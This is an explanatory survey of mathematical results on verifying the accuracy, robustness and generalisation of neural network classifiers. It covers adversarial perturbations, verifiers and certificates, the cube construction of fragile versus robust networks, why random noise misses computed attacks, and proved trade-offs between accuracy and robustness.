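# Mathematical limits on verifying accuracy, robustness and generalisation in deep learning

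## What does it mean to verify that a neural network is accurate and robust?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through examples. Companies and researchers use neural networks to sort photographs, medical scans and sensor readings into categories. Verifying a network means proving that it has a stated property, which is stronger than seeing it do well in tests. An accurate network gives the right answers, and a robust one keeps its answer when somebody changes the input slightly. Mathematicians have proved theorems about how hard it is to make a network both accurate and robust, and how hard it is to know that it is both. These theorems rest on a few definitions, and a network with two inputs is enough to illustrate them.

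### Networks, data and training

The usual object of study is the feedforward ReLU network. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image's pixels, and the list passes through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine map: it multiplies the list by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b. Between one affine map and the next comes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns every negative number in the list into zero and leaves the others alone. A network with three affine maps therefore computes

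f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

In a feedforward network, the calculation never loops back. Each entry in an intermediate list is a neuron, and the architecture is the number of layers and neurons. An architecture is fixed if the engineers choose it before training and independently of the data.

A classifier is a network whose output assigns the input to a class. Normally the last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score determines the class. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, breaks ties in favour of the class listed first, so that every input has exactly one class. With only two classes, the sign of a single output number is enough to determine the class.

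A neural network is trained on examples with known labels. A loss function compares the network's output on an example with the label. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) uses loss functions that are zero exactly when the two agree. The total (or average) loss over the examples is the empirical risk, and training adjusts the network's weights and biases to reduce it. Engineers hold back other examples, the test data, to estimate generalisation, which is how well the network does on inputs not used in training. Empirical risk depends only on the network's outputs on the examples used to calculate it, and not on its outputs for other inputs, however close they are to those examples.

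### When a small change alters the answer

A network can classify a picture correctly and still misclassify one that looks identical to a person. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin gave a photograph of a peacock to SqueezeNet, an 18-layer image classifier trained on more than a million ImageNet pictures, and it classified the photograph correctly. They then used an algorithm with access to the network's inner workings to compute a tiny change to the pixels, aimed at the class "scorpion". A person cannot see the change, but the network now classified the picture as a scorpion. Similar changes made it classify the picture as a Rottweiler and as a toaster. They stress that they did not search for a picture that would work, as experiments suggest that all convolutional networks have this weakness on almost any image.

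The change to the peacock is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input that changes the network's answer but not the correct one. The size of a perturbation is commonly measured in two ways. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates of two inputs. Largest-coordinate distance is the biggest difference in any single coordinate, so limiting it to r lets every pixel change by up to r independently of the others. With two coordinates, the points within distance r of an input form a disc under Euclidean distance and a square under largest-coordinate distance. A network is robust at radius r around an input if it gives the same class to every input within distance r of it.

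Researchers usually use modest radii. With brightness running from 0 to 1, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses largest-coordinate radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A radius of 8/255 is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale that computers commonly use. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of methods for proving robustness, points out that at radius 0.5 an attacker can turn any image into the same flat grey. A network that was robust at that radius around every image would therefore have to put all images in one class. The radius is a modelling choice, and it makes sense only if the right answer stays the same throughout the region it allows.

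A network can be robust without being accurate. A function that outputs "peacock" for every input is robust at every radius, and Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues call such a model "perfectly robust yet useless". SqueezeNet, by contrast, classified the photograph correctly but misclassified a copy that nobody could tell apart from it. A network therefore needs both properties, and some authors include accuracy in their definition of robustness. Li and colleagues compare the network's answers near an input with the true label, so a wrong answer at the input itself counts as a failure. Other papers compare those answers with the network's own answer at the input, so correctness has to be checked separately.

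### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider the network

g(x₁, x₂) = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

with class A when g is positive and class B otherwise. The first affine map produces the two differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the ReLU acts on each, and the second affine map subtracts both results from 1.5. At (0, 0) the value is 1.5, so the class is A.

To find how far the input can move before the class changes, we first simplify g. The differences x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ are opposites, so at most one of the ReLU terms is above zero, and together they equal |x₁ − x₂|. Therefore g = 1.5 − |x₁ − x₂|. If each coordinate can move away from zero by up to r, the gap between them is widest when one goes up by r and the other goes down by r, which makes it 2r. The lowest value of g in this square is therefore 1.5 − 2r, at the corners (r, −r) and (−r, r). This is positive exactly when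 r is below 0.75, so the network is robust around (0, 0) only at radii below 0.75. At 0.75 itself the corners give g = 0, which counts as class B; if zero counted as class A, the network would be robust at 0.75 too. Under Euclidean distance the widest gap is √2 times r, so the limit rises to 1.5/√2, about 1.06.

Ordinary testing can easily miss this limit. At r = 0.8 the network is not robust, but moving one coordinate at a time never brings g below 0.7. Points picked at random in the square land in class B only about 4 times in 1,000, because the failures sit in two tiny triangles at opposite corners. Real classifiers are similar. According to the survey with the peacock, random changes usually harm them much less than computed ones, so random stress tests are not enough. The survey also explains why such small changes can alter a classifier's answer. The movements of two coordinates add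 up in g. In a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size 1, changing every input by r can shift the total by n times r. For a picture made of 150,000 numbers, changing each by 1/255 can shift the total by nearly 600.

### Certificates and verifiers

The argument that gave 0.75 is a certificate, meaning a proof that a network is robust within a stated radius of a stated input. A verifier is a program that looks for such proofs or, more exactly, decides whether a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Li and colleagues describe the task as minimising the margin, which is the score of the right class minus the score of a rival class, over all allowed inputs. If the smallest margin is positive against every rival, no perturbation within the radius can change the answer. For g, the smallest margin was 1.5 − 2r.

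Finding the exact minimum takes a lot of computation for a large network. As *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains, many verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the minimum, which takes less computation. If the bound is positive, the network is robust; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. A crude verifier of this kind might treat the two ReLU terms in g as though both could be large at once, and it would then fail to certify some radii below 0.75 at which the network is robust.

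A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. The crude program is sound, and so is a program that always returns "unknown". A complete verifier decides every case, given enough time, though definitions of completeness vary. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) requires only that a complete verifier return "true" whenever the property holds. By that definition, a search for adversarial perturbations is complete if it returns "true" whenever it finds none, but it is not sound.

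Each certificate covers one input, while certified accuracy covers a whole test set. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier has certified at the stated radius. Suppose the test set for g consists of (0, 0) with label A and (2, 0) with label B. The network classifies both correctly, since g(2, 0) = −0.5. But (2, 0) is closer to the boundary, and its class stays the same only up to r = 0.25. With a complete verifier, the certified accuracy of g is 100% at radius 0.2, 50% at radius 0.5 and zero at radius 0.8.

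For larger networks, the true figure usually lies between two measurements. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, an attack makes it mislabel 25 of those, and a verifier certifies 40 others as robust. Then the network is both correct and robust on between 40 and 65 images, with 25 undecided.

### Five questions

A different network, h(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(x₁), does better on the same two points. It again assigns class A when the value is positive. It also labels both points correctly, and it is robust around both of them at every radius below 1. If the loss simply counts mistakes, g and h both have an empirical risk of zero, so a training procedure that uses only the empirical risk cannot distinguish them. Whether h exists is therefore a separate question from whether training can find it. People who argue about whether AI "can be made robust" often confuse these two questions,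 and there are three more that they can confuse with them.

1. Does there exist a network, perhaps of a fixed architecture, that is both accurate and robust on the problem?
2. Can a training algorithm find such a network from the data?
3. Can a verifier decide whether a particular finished network is robust, and at what cost?
4. Does a proof about the network as a mathematical function still hold for the program that runs on a real machine?
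5. Does a proof about the examples at hand say anything about inputs that nobody has seen yet?

An answer to one of these questions rarely settles another. A proof that a good network exists may give no way to compute its weights, so Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) treat existence and computation as separate problems in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. Computation is even harder if the algorithm can read its data only approximately. A failed training run also does not show that no good network exists.

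Verification starts from an existing network, so it can be hard even where training went well. Wurm treats it as a family of yes-or-no problems and sorts them into complexity classes. If a verifier runs out of time, we still don't know whether the network is robust. Szász and colleagues point out that even a finished proof is about a function of exact real numbers, whereas the deployed program rounds, and its sums can depend on the order in which the machine adds the terms. A certificate for g at (0, 0) also covers only a square around (0, 0). To know how many future inputs will fall inside that square, or inside the squares around the other test points, we would need to know where inputs come from, and we can't learn that from the weights of g.

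### Smale's 18th problem

Part of this research traces back to a list of 18 open problems that Steve Smale compiled in the 1990s. Vladimir Arnold, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, had invited colleagues to describe great problems for the coming century, as David Hilbert had done in 1900. The last problem on Smale's list, published in *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* (Smale, 1998), is "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Smale had said he preferred precise problems, ideally with a yes-or-no answer. This problem doesn't fit that description, but his remarks on it are more definite. He wanted mathematical models of intelligence that work with approximate inputs, allow for rounding, account for the amount of computation required, and include learning. He named neural nets as one source of the mathematics for learning.

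Anders Hansen and his co-authors used Smale's problem to frame their work on unstable networks. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, connected it with the conjecture that trained classifiers learn simple but unstable patterns instead of the ones people use. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022) named the problem in the subtitle of *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, and Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić present their theorems as contributions to it. The connection is reasonable but limited, because Smale asked about intelligence in general and these papers deal with particular classes of networks and computational tasks. Research on how hard it is to check a finished network developed largely independently of Smale's list, from logic, complexity theory and the engineering of verifiers.

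## Can a network that passes every test still fail after a tiny change to its input?

The small networks g and h classify the same two points correctly, but at (2, 0) h withstands changes four times as large as g does. Bastounis and colleagues proved in 2023 that robustness can be much worse than in this example. A network can classify every training and test example correctly and still change its answer on nearly half of them after almost any tiny change to the input. Another network with the same architecture is robust and also has zero empirical risk.

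### The theorem

The inputs are lists of n numbers between −1 and 1, and there are two classes. The networks use ReLU or a similar function and have at least one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), the first with at least 2n neurons. The last layer outputs only a class, which is A if its total is zero or more and B if the total is negative. The loss compares only this class with the label. The training and test data together contain M examples, all drawn independently from one distribution.

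Points of different classes are at least ε/√n apart, where ε can be any positive number below √n − 1. Perturbations have a Euclidean length of at most α/√n, where α can be any positive number below ε/2. For every n ≥ 2 and every such ε, there is an infinite family of distributions for which the following holds.

1. **A fragile network.** Some network has zero loss on all M examples. Yet for any q between 0 and ½, with probability at least 1 − e^(−2q²M), at least (½ − q)M of the examples have a perturbation within the limit that changes the network's answer. A random perturbation from the ball of radius α/√n changes the answer on any one of these examples with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ. It changes the answer on m of them at once with probability at least 1 − m/2ⁿ.
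2. **A robust network.** Another network with the same architecture also has zero loss, and it is robust at radius α/√n around every example, however many there are. The weights and biases of the fragile and the robust network can differ by as little as one likes, or by as much.
3. **Other distributions.** The robust network fails elsewhere. On some distributions it has zero loss and is as fragile as the first network. On others it is robust on the whole sample with probability (1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)^M, while the next input has a chance of k/2ⁿ⁺¹ of being one where an arbitrarily small change alters the answer. Here k is the number of weak points that the distribution contains.

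### A cube inside a sphere

The proof is a geometric construction. For example, with n = 20, ε = 1 and α = 0.4, it starts with the sphere of radius 1 in 20 dimensions and a cube inside it whose corners touch the sphere. Each coordinate of a corner is 1/√20 or −1/√20, about ±0.224, and the cube has 2²⁰ corners, slightly more than a million.

Class A consists only of these corners, which are equally likely and together make up half of the distribution. Class B lies on the same sphere but outside a second cube that is 1 + ε times as large, in this case twice. Every point in class B therefore has at least one coordinate above 0.447 or below −0.447. No data lie anywhere else, so the two classes are well separated.

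The fragile network uses the surface of the first cube as its boundary. With ReLU it computes

f(x) = −[ReLU(x₁ − 0.224) + ReLU(−x₁ − 0.224) + … + ReLU(x₂₀ − 0.224) + ReLU(−x₂₀ − 0.224)].

Each of the 40 neurons measures how far one coordinate has gone past one face of the cube. Inside the cube or on its surface, all 40 values are zero, so the total is zero and the answer is A. Outside, at least one value is positive, so the total is negative and the answer is B. The network therefore correctly classifies every point the distribution can produce, and it will make no mistakes on any test set drawn from that distribution.

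But each corner lies on 20 faces. If any coordinate moves outwards by 0.001, the total falls to −0.001 and the answer becomes B. A small random perturbation leaves the answer unchanged only if it moves all 20 coordinates inwards. Each coordinate is equally likely to move inwards or outwards, independently of the others, so this happens with probability 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

To build the robust network, Bastounis and colleagues move the faces outwards by the factor 1 + ε/2, which replaces 0.224 with 0.335. A corner now has to move by 0.112 in some coordinate before the answer changes, and points in class B are at least 0.112 from the boundary on the other side. The perturbations have length at most 0.4/√20, about 0.089, so they can't move a point across the boundary. The robust network has the same 40 neurons and weights as f, and only the biases differ.

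With M = 10,000 examples and q = 0.05, about 5,000 of the examples should be corners. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, puts the chance of fewer than 4,500 at no more than e^(−50), or about 2 in 10²². So f is almost certainly fragile on at least 4,500 of the 10,000 examples, although it answers all of them correctly. A single random vector of length at most 0.089 changes the answer on all of 4,500 given corners with probability at least 99.6%. Such a vector normally changes the answer at every one of the million corners except the one where it points inwards in every coordinate.

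The same construction can make the robust network as fragile as f. If class A sits on the corners of the larger cube, with faces at 0.335, the data lie on that network's boundary. To hide the failures, Bastounis and colleagues move only k of the original corners out to the larger cube. With k = 1, a sample of 10,000 misses the moved corner about 99.5% of the time. Certificates for every example in the sample would then be correct but would not cover that corner.

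### How much the theorem proves

The theorem's title includes the word "undetectability", which holds only for someone who checks only the loss. The loss can't distinguish the two networks, just as it couldn't distinguish g and h, but a simple noise test can. If a tester adds a random vector to each of ten test points, there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one of the ten is a corner, and the network's answer at that point will almost certainly change.

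The noise test works so well because the data lie exactly on the boundary, by design. Any cube with faces between 0.224 and 0.447 would give zero loss, and f is the extreme case. If we move its faces outwards by 0.05, the corners are still vulnerable to perturbations of length 0.089, but a random perturbation from the ball of that radius changes the answer only about 5.5% of the time. With the same proportions in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a small colour photograph, it would practically never do so. Adversarial perturbations therefore still exist after a small shift of the boundary, but the claim that almost any perturbation changes the answer depends on the data lying exactly on the boundary.

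The family of distributions is also narrower than "uncountably large" suggests. Class A is on the same corners in all the distributions used for the fragile network, while the position of class B can vary. Putting all of class B at a single permitted point already gives uncountably many distributions, one for each point. The size of the family therefore doesn't show how often real data look like this. The theorem shows that f exists and that a zero loss doesn't exclude it, but not that training would produce it. An earlier theorem by Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić is stronger in this respect, because it shows that every accurate network of a fixed architecture is fragile.

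Bastounis and colleagues claim that the fragile and the robust network can have almost identical weights and biases. To achieve this, they multiply the weights and biases in the hidden layer by a positive number κ, which leaves every classification unchanged because only the sign of the total matters. The two networks then have the same weights, and their biases differ by κε/(2√n). With κ = 1 in our example, the biases have sizes 0.224 and 0.335 and the gap is 0.112. With κ = 0.001, the gap is 0.000112, but the biases have shrunk by the same factor.

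For ReLU, the gap divided by the fragile network's bias is always ε/2, which is 50% here. A smaller ε would narrow this relative gap, but it would also shrink the radius at which the second network is robust. So the result gives no reason to think that a rounding error in the weights would turn the robust network into the fragile one. But it shows that the absolute distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to whether they are equally robust.

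### Would regularisation or different training help?

Engineers often regularise a network during training, for example by penalising large weights or by limiting the Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. The survey by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin mentions Parseval networks, which keep the Lipschitz constant of every layer below one. According to Bastounis and colleagues, these methods don't remove the instability in their theorem. They multiply the inputs to the neurons of f by a tiny factor, which makes the Lipschitz constant of the total as small as they like. The total still changes sign in the same places, so the classifier is exactly as fragile as before.

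That argument is correct, but it concerns only a limit on the Lipschitz constant by itself. If the total at some input is at least m away from zero and the Lipschitz constant is at most K, no change shorter than m/K can alter the answer. Shrinking m and K in proportion leaves this bound the same, while raising m for a given K protects the input against larger changes. At the corners, the total of f is exactly zero, so m is zero there whatever K is. Penalising large weights could even favour f over the robust network, since f has smaller biases at the same scale.

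Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a gap between the classes does not guarantee robustness, since f is fragile even though their two classes are well separated. They explain that the algorithm has to draw a boundary somewhere and has no information that the data lie directly on it.

In the theorem, the loss depends only on the final answer, A or B. The losses that engineers normally use for training depend on the score before that last step. Under such a loss, the corners would count as undecided, because their score is exactly zero. The same would be true for the robust network, because its total is zero throughout the larger cube. Training with such a loss would therefore tend to move away from both networks as constructed. For example, adding a small positive constant to the total of f improves the scores at the corners and moves the boundary off them. The theorem doesn't establish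 how far from the corners the boundary would end up.

Bastounis and colleagues see promise in adversarial training, in which the network also learns from perturbed copies of its examples. Their reservation is that a guarantee requires checking every point in a ball around every example, which can take an overwhelming amount of computation when n is large. Much less is needed to expose the failure of f, because with one randomly perturbed copy of each example, keeping the original label, f would misclassify almost every copy of a corner. The failures of real classifiers are seldom so easy to find.

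### Why random noise usually finds nothing

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, studied networks that tolerate heavy random noise but fail after a much smaller change computed to cause an error. They call this combination the "paradox of apparent stability" and explain it by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. All six authors had also worked on the 2023 theorem.

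Suppose an input is at distance d from a flat stretch of the boundary, and a tester adds a random vector from a ball of radius R, larger than d. Only the part of the vector perpendicular to the boundary changes the input's distance from it. A computed attack points entirely in that direction, but a random vector spreads its length over all n directions, so its part in any one of them is typically about R/√n. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, and the square root of 3,072 is about 55, so noise ten times as long as the shortest attack typically moves the photograph less than a fifth of the way to the boundary.

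Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing is at most

½ (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2).

The proof compares volumes. The perturbations that cross the boundary form a cap of the ball, and this cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius √(R² − d²). In n dimensions, volume grows with the nth power of the radius, which gives the formula. When R = 10d, the chance is at most 45% for n = 20 and at most one in ten million for n = 3,072.

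A second model shows that high accuracy, fragility and apparent stability can occur together. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the boundary is the plane halfway between the two centres, at distance d from each. In high dimensions, errors are rare even when d is small and the balls overlap almost completely, because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to any given plane through its centre. A typical point is therefore about d from the boundary, on the correct side but easy to attack.

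With d = 0.05, n = 10,000 and points spread evenly through each ball, the bounds give at most 2 errors per million points. For at least 99.9998% of points, some perturbation of length 0.1 causes a misclassification, but a random perturbation from the ball of that radius does so at most about 3 times in 100,000. An attacker can find the right direction without searching, because the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) points straight at the boundary. A perturbation that pushes one point 0.1 past the boundary also makes the network misclassify nearly every other point of the same class. Sutton and colleagues extend these results to curved boundaries and more general distributions, with bounds that depend on how sharply the boundary bends.

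The effect extends beyond classifiers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) covers a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of random inputs. As the number of inputs grows, the gap between the model's ordinary error and its error under random perturbations vanishes if one ignores some fixed share of the perturbations, however small, but the gap under the worst perturbations does not vanish.

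A third model reconciles these results with the cube, where random noise revealed the network's fragility at once. Sutton and colleagues cut a ball in half, assign each half to one class, and pull the halves apart until each flat face is at distance d from the boundary. For any positive d, the chance that noise of a fixed radius changes the answer falls towards zero as the dimension rises. If d is zero, the chance doesn't fall towards zero, and for noise of radius 1 it stays at 12% or more in the limit of many dimensions. Random noise can therefore reveal fragility when the data touch the boundary, but a small positive distance is enough to hide it. In the cube construction, that distance is zero and each corner touches 20 faces instead of one.

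### What happened with real images

Sutton and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets. For CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and a German traffic sign dataset, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes they studied. For ImageNet, they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes, ResNet50 and VGG19. They moved each correctly classified image along the gradient of the loss, trying 256 step lengths, and recorded the shortest one that changed the network's answer. Then they tried 2,000 random perturbations of the image, drawn from balls with radii up to ten times that length, and counted the image as exposed if any of them changed the answer.

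The table gives results for images the networks had not trained on. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over pairs of classes. The noise columns show the share of attackable images that noise exposed.

| Images | Accuracy | Open to computed attack | Exposed by noise, 2 × attack length | Exposed by noise, 5 × | Exposed by noise, 10 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
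| Fashion MNIST | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

Noise of the same length as the attack exposed fewer than 0.3% of the attackable test images for every pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Noise was also least effective on ImageNet, where each image has 150,528 numbers, as the theory predicts. The comparison isn't controlled, because the ImageNet networks also have different designs and many more classes.

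Under the flat-boundary formula, 2,000 attempts with noise ten times the attack length should expose at most about 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images, but the experiment exposed around 40%. For one picture of a cat, the computed attack had length 1.94, and noise ten times as long changed the answer in 83 of 2,000 attempts. If the boundary were flat, that rate would put it only about 0.6 away from the picture. Either a much shorter attack exists, or the boundary bends towards the picture in other directions. The first explanation is plausible, since the experimenters searched along only one direction per image and their attack lengths are upper limits on the length of the shortest attack.

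This makes very strong noise a better test than the simple model suggests, but it does not test small changes. One of the noise patterns that left the cat correctly classified changed some values by as much as 1.83, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, while the successful attack changed no value by more than 0.19.

Sutton and colleagues conclude that methods which add noise to detect or prevent attacks may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. This applies well to testers who use random noise to search for an adversarial perturbation. It applies less clearly to methods that replace the network's answer with a majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. These methods certify the vote, which is easier when noise seldom changes the network's answer.

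They also tried training with noise on CIFAR-10. A network trained without noise to tell ships from trucks had 95.8% accuracy on test images, and 78% of the images it classified correctly were open to attack. Adding noise of up to 0.1 to every value during training lowered accuracy slightly, to 94.8%, and raised the share open to attack to 95%. With noise of up to 1, that share fell to 62%, but accuracy fell to 74.6%. For birds and cats, noise of up to 1 reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 76.4% and raised the share open to attack from 90% to 92%. Even the improvement for ships and trucks may be partly due to which images are counted. Images close to the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network is likely to misclassify many of them before any attack, which removes them from the count.

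## Must an accurate classifier give up robustness?

Training with heavy noise made the networks of Sutton and colleagues less accurate. Such drops in accuracy could come from the task itself, in which case no training method can avoid them, or from the network or its training, in which case a better method might help. Mathematicians have proved trade-offs of both kinds, and the assumptions in each proof determine which real tasks it covers.

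### Geometry in many dimensions

Take all points at distance 1 from the origin in n dimensions. Let class A be the half of this sphere where the first coordinate is positive, and class B the other half. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin use this example in their survey. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average of x₁² over the sphere is 1/n. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be many times its average, and here it gives

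P(|x₁| ≥ n^(−1/4)) ≤ 1/√n.

For n = 10,000, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 1%, so at least 99% of random points lie within 0.1 of the plane that separates the classes. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound. In 10,000 dimensions x₁ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so 99% of the points are actually within about 0.026 of the plane.

This is an example of concentration of measure: in many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere lies close to any region that covers a fair share of it. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used it to prove a limit for every classifier on the sphere, whatever the shape of its boundary. Suppose the classifier assigns class c to at most half of the sphere, and the density of class c is nowhere more than V times that of an even spread. A random point of class c is then either misclassified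 or within distance ε of a point with a different answer, with probability at least

1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where ε is the distance along the surface. The proof starts from the region where the classifier does not answer c, which covers at least half of the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about how little boundary a region of given size can have), the points within ε of this region cover at least as much as the points within ε of a half-sphere. Very little of the sphere is left over, and class c can put at most V times that share of its points there. In the example with two halves, V is 2, and at ε = 0.05 only about 5 points in a million escape.

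But a change that carries a point across the plane also changes the right answer, so it is not an adversarial perturbation in the sense used so far. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes results that count any change in the classifier's answer from results that count only moves into an error region, where the classifier is wrong. Under the stricter definition, a classifier that makes no mistakes is safe, but one that makes even a few is not. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere in 10,000 dimensions, at least half of all points lie within 0.024 of a mistake and at least 99% lie within 0.047, wherever the mistakes are. Keeping half of the points more than 0.1 away from every mistake would require an error rate below 10⁻²³. Accuracy and robustness don't conflict on this sphere, since fewer mistakes mean more robustness, but even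 modest robustness requires an accuracy that nobody could reach or measure.

Images don't lie on a sphere. If every pixel value is between 0 and 1, they lie in a cube, for which Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar bound. Under Euclidean distance, the probability is at least

1 − U e^(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of class c compared with an even spread over the cube. With U = 2 and ε = 1, this is 99.94% in any number of dimensions. The opposite corners of the cube are √n apart, or 388 for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, so a change of length 1 is tiny.

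The difficulty is that U can be astronomically large for real images. If a class spreads evenly over 99% of the range of each pixel, and the pixels are independent, then U for an ImageNet picture is 0.99^(−150,528), or about 10⁶⁵⁷. At ε = 10, the factor that multiplies U is only about 10⁻²⁷⁵, so the bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are also strongly correlated, which concentrates the images much further. The bound is also weak for largest-coordinate distance. At the common radius of 8/255, it is negative even for U = 1, and Shafahi and colleagues show that this is mostly due to the geometry of the cube, not a flaw in their proof.

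They also show that adding dimensions does not by itself make classifiers less robust. If every pixel of an MNIST digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the number of dimensions rises by a factor of b². The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool even the best classifier rises by a factor of b, but so does the length of the image, so the relative size of the perturbation stays the same. Ordinary training did produce more fragile networks on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, so the extra fragility came from ordinary training.

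Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost as many input values. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which makes U smaller, but acknowledge that nobody can know the exact limit for a real collection of images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies a related inequality to convolutional networks with random weights. This approach avoids assumptions about U but does not account for training.

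### Features that an attacker can override

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a direct conflict between accuracy and robustness that remains even with unlimited data. The proof uses a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

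With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, although each weak feature has moved by only a small fraction of its standard deviation. The same attack hardly affects the first feature, whose two values are 2 apart.

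For an attacker who can change each feature by 2η or more, Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most

pδ/(1 − p).

Robust accuracy here is the share of inputs the classifier still gets right under the worst allowed change. If p = 0.95 and the ordinary error rate is 1%, robust accuracy is at most 19%.

In 5% of ordinary inputs, the first feature is wrong but the weak features still match the true label. A classifier that errs on only 1% of all inputs can follow the first feature in at most a fifth of these cases. Under attack, the first feature is right 95% of the time, but the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. The classifier cannot distinguish this from the rare ordinary case, so it again follows the first feature at most a fifth of the time, which makes it correct on at most 19%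 of attacked inputs. The total is lower if the classifier makes some of its ordinary mistakes on other inputs.

The bound on robust accuracy rises quickly as ordinary accuracy falls. With 4% error it is 76%, and with 5% error it is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the first feature. So in this example, giving up four percentage points of ordinary accuracy can raise robust accuracy from at most 19% to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for a standard type of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives p for both, so it raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy.

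The bound disappears if p is 1, meaning that the robust features determine the label completely. People seem to classify most photographs using features that small pixel changes don't affect, which suggests that p is close to 1 for many image tasks. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use fragile features that people ignore. They add that networks may rely on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. Their experiments are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training data were scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when the full datasets were used.

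### Inputs without one right answer

A photograph of a dog from behind can look like a cat. If the picture doesn't contain enough information to decide, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) studied how the Bayes error limits robustness. They count a classifier as robust at an input only if it is right about everything that could occur within the radius, so no classifier can be robust at or near an input whose label is uncertain.

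For K equally treated classes, the paper's simplest inequality puts the share of inputs without robustness at no less than K/(K − 1) times the Bayes error. With ten classes and a Bayes error of 5%, this lower bound is only 5.6%. The paper's larger figures use the more usual definition of robustness, which requires the answers at nearby points to match the label of the original input. The paper blurs each class's distribution over the radius, which makes the classes overlap more, and calculates the share of inputs that the best possible classifier could still get right. For two overlapping crescents of points in the plane, whose distribution is known exactly, the upper limit is 85.72% at a radius of 0.15. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%.

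For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun report a limit of 67.49%, not far above the best certified figure they cite, 62.84% in 2023. This limit is much less secure because nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs. They estimated it by placing a small bump of probability at each known image. In 3,072 dimensions, a dataset of this size leaves almost all of the space empty, and the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The limit could therefore be wrong even if the theorem is correct.

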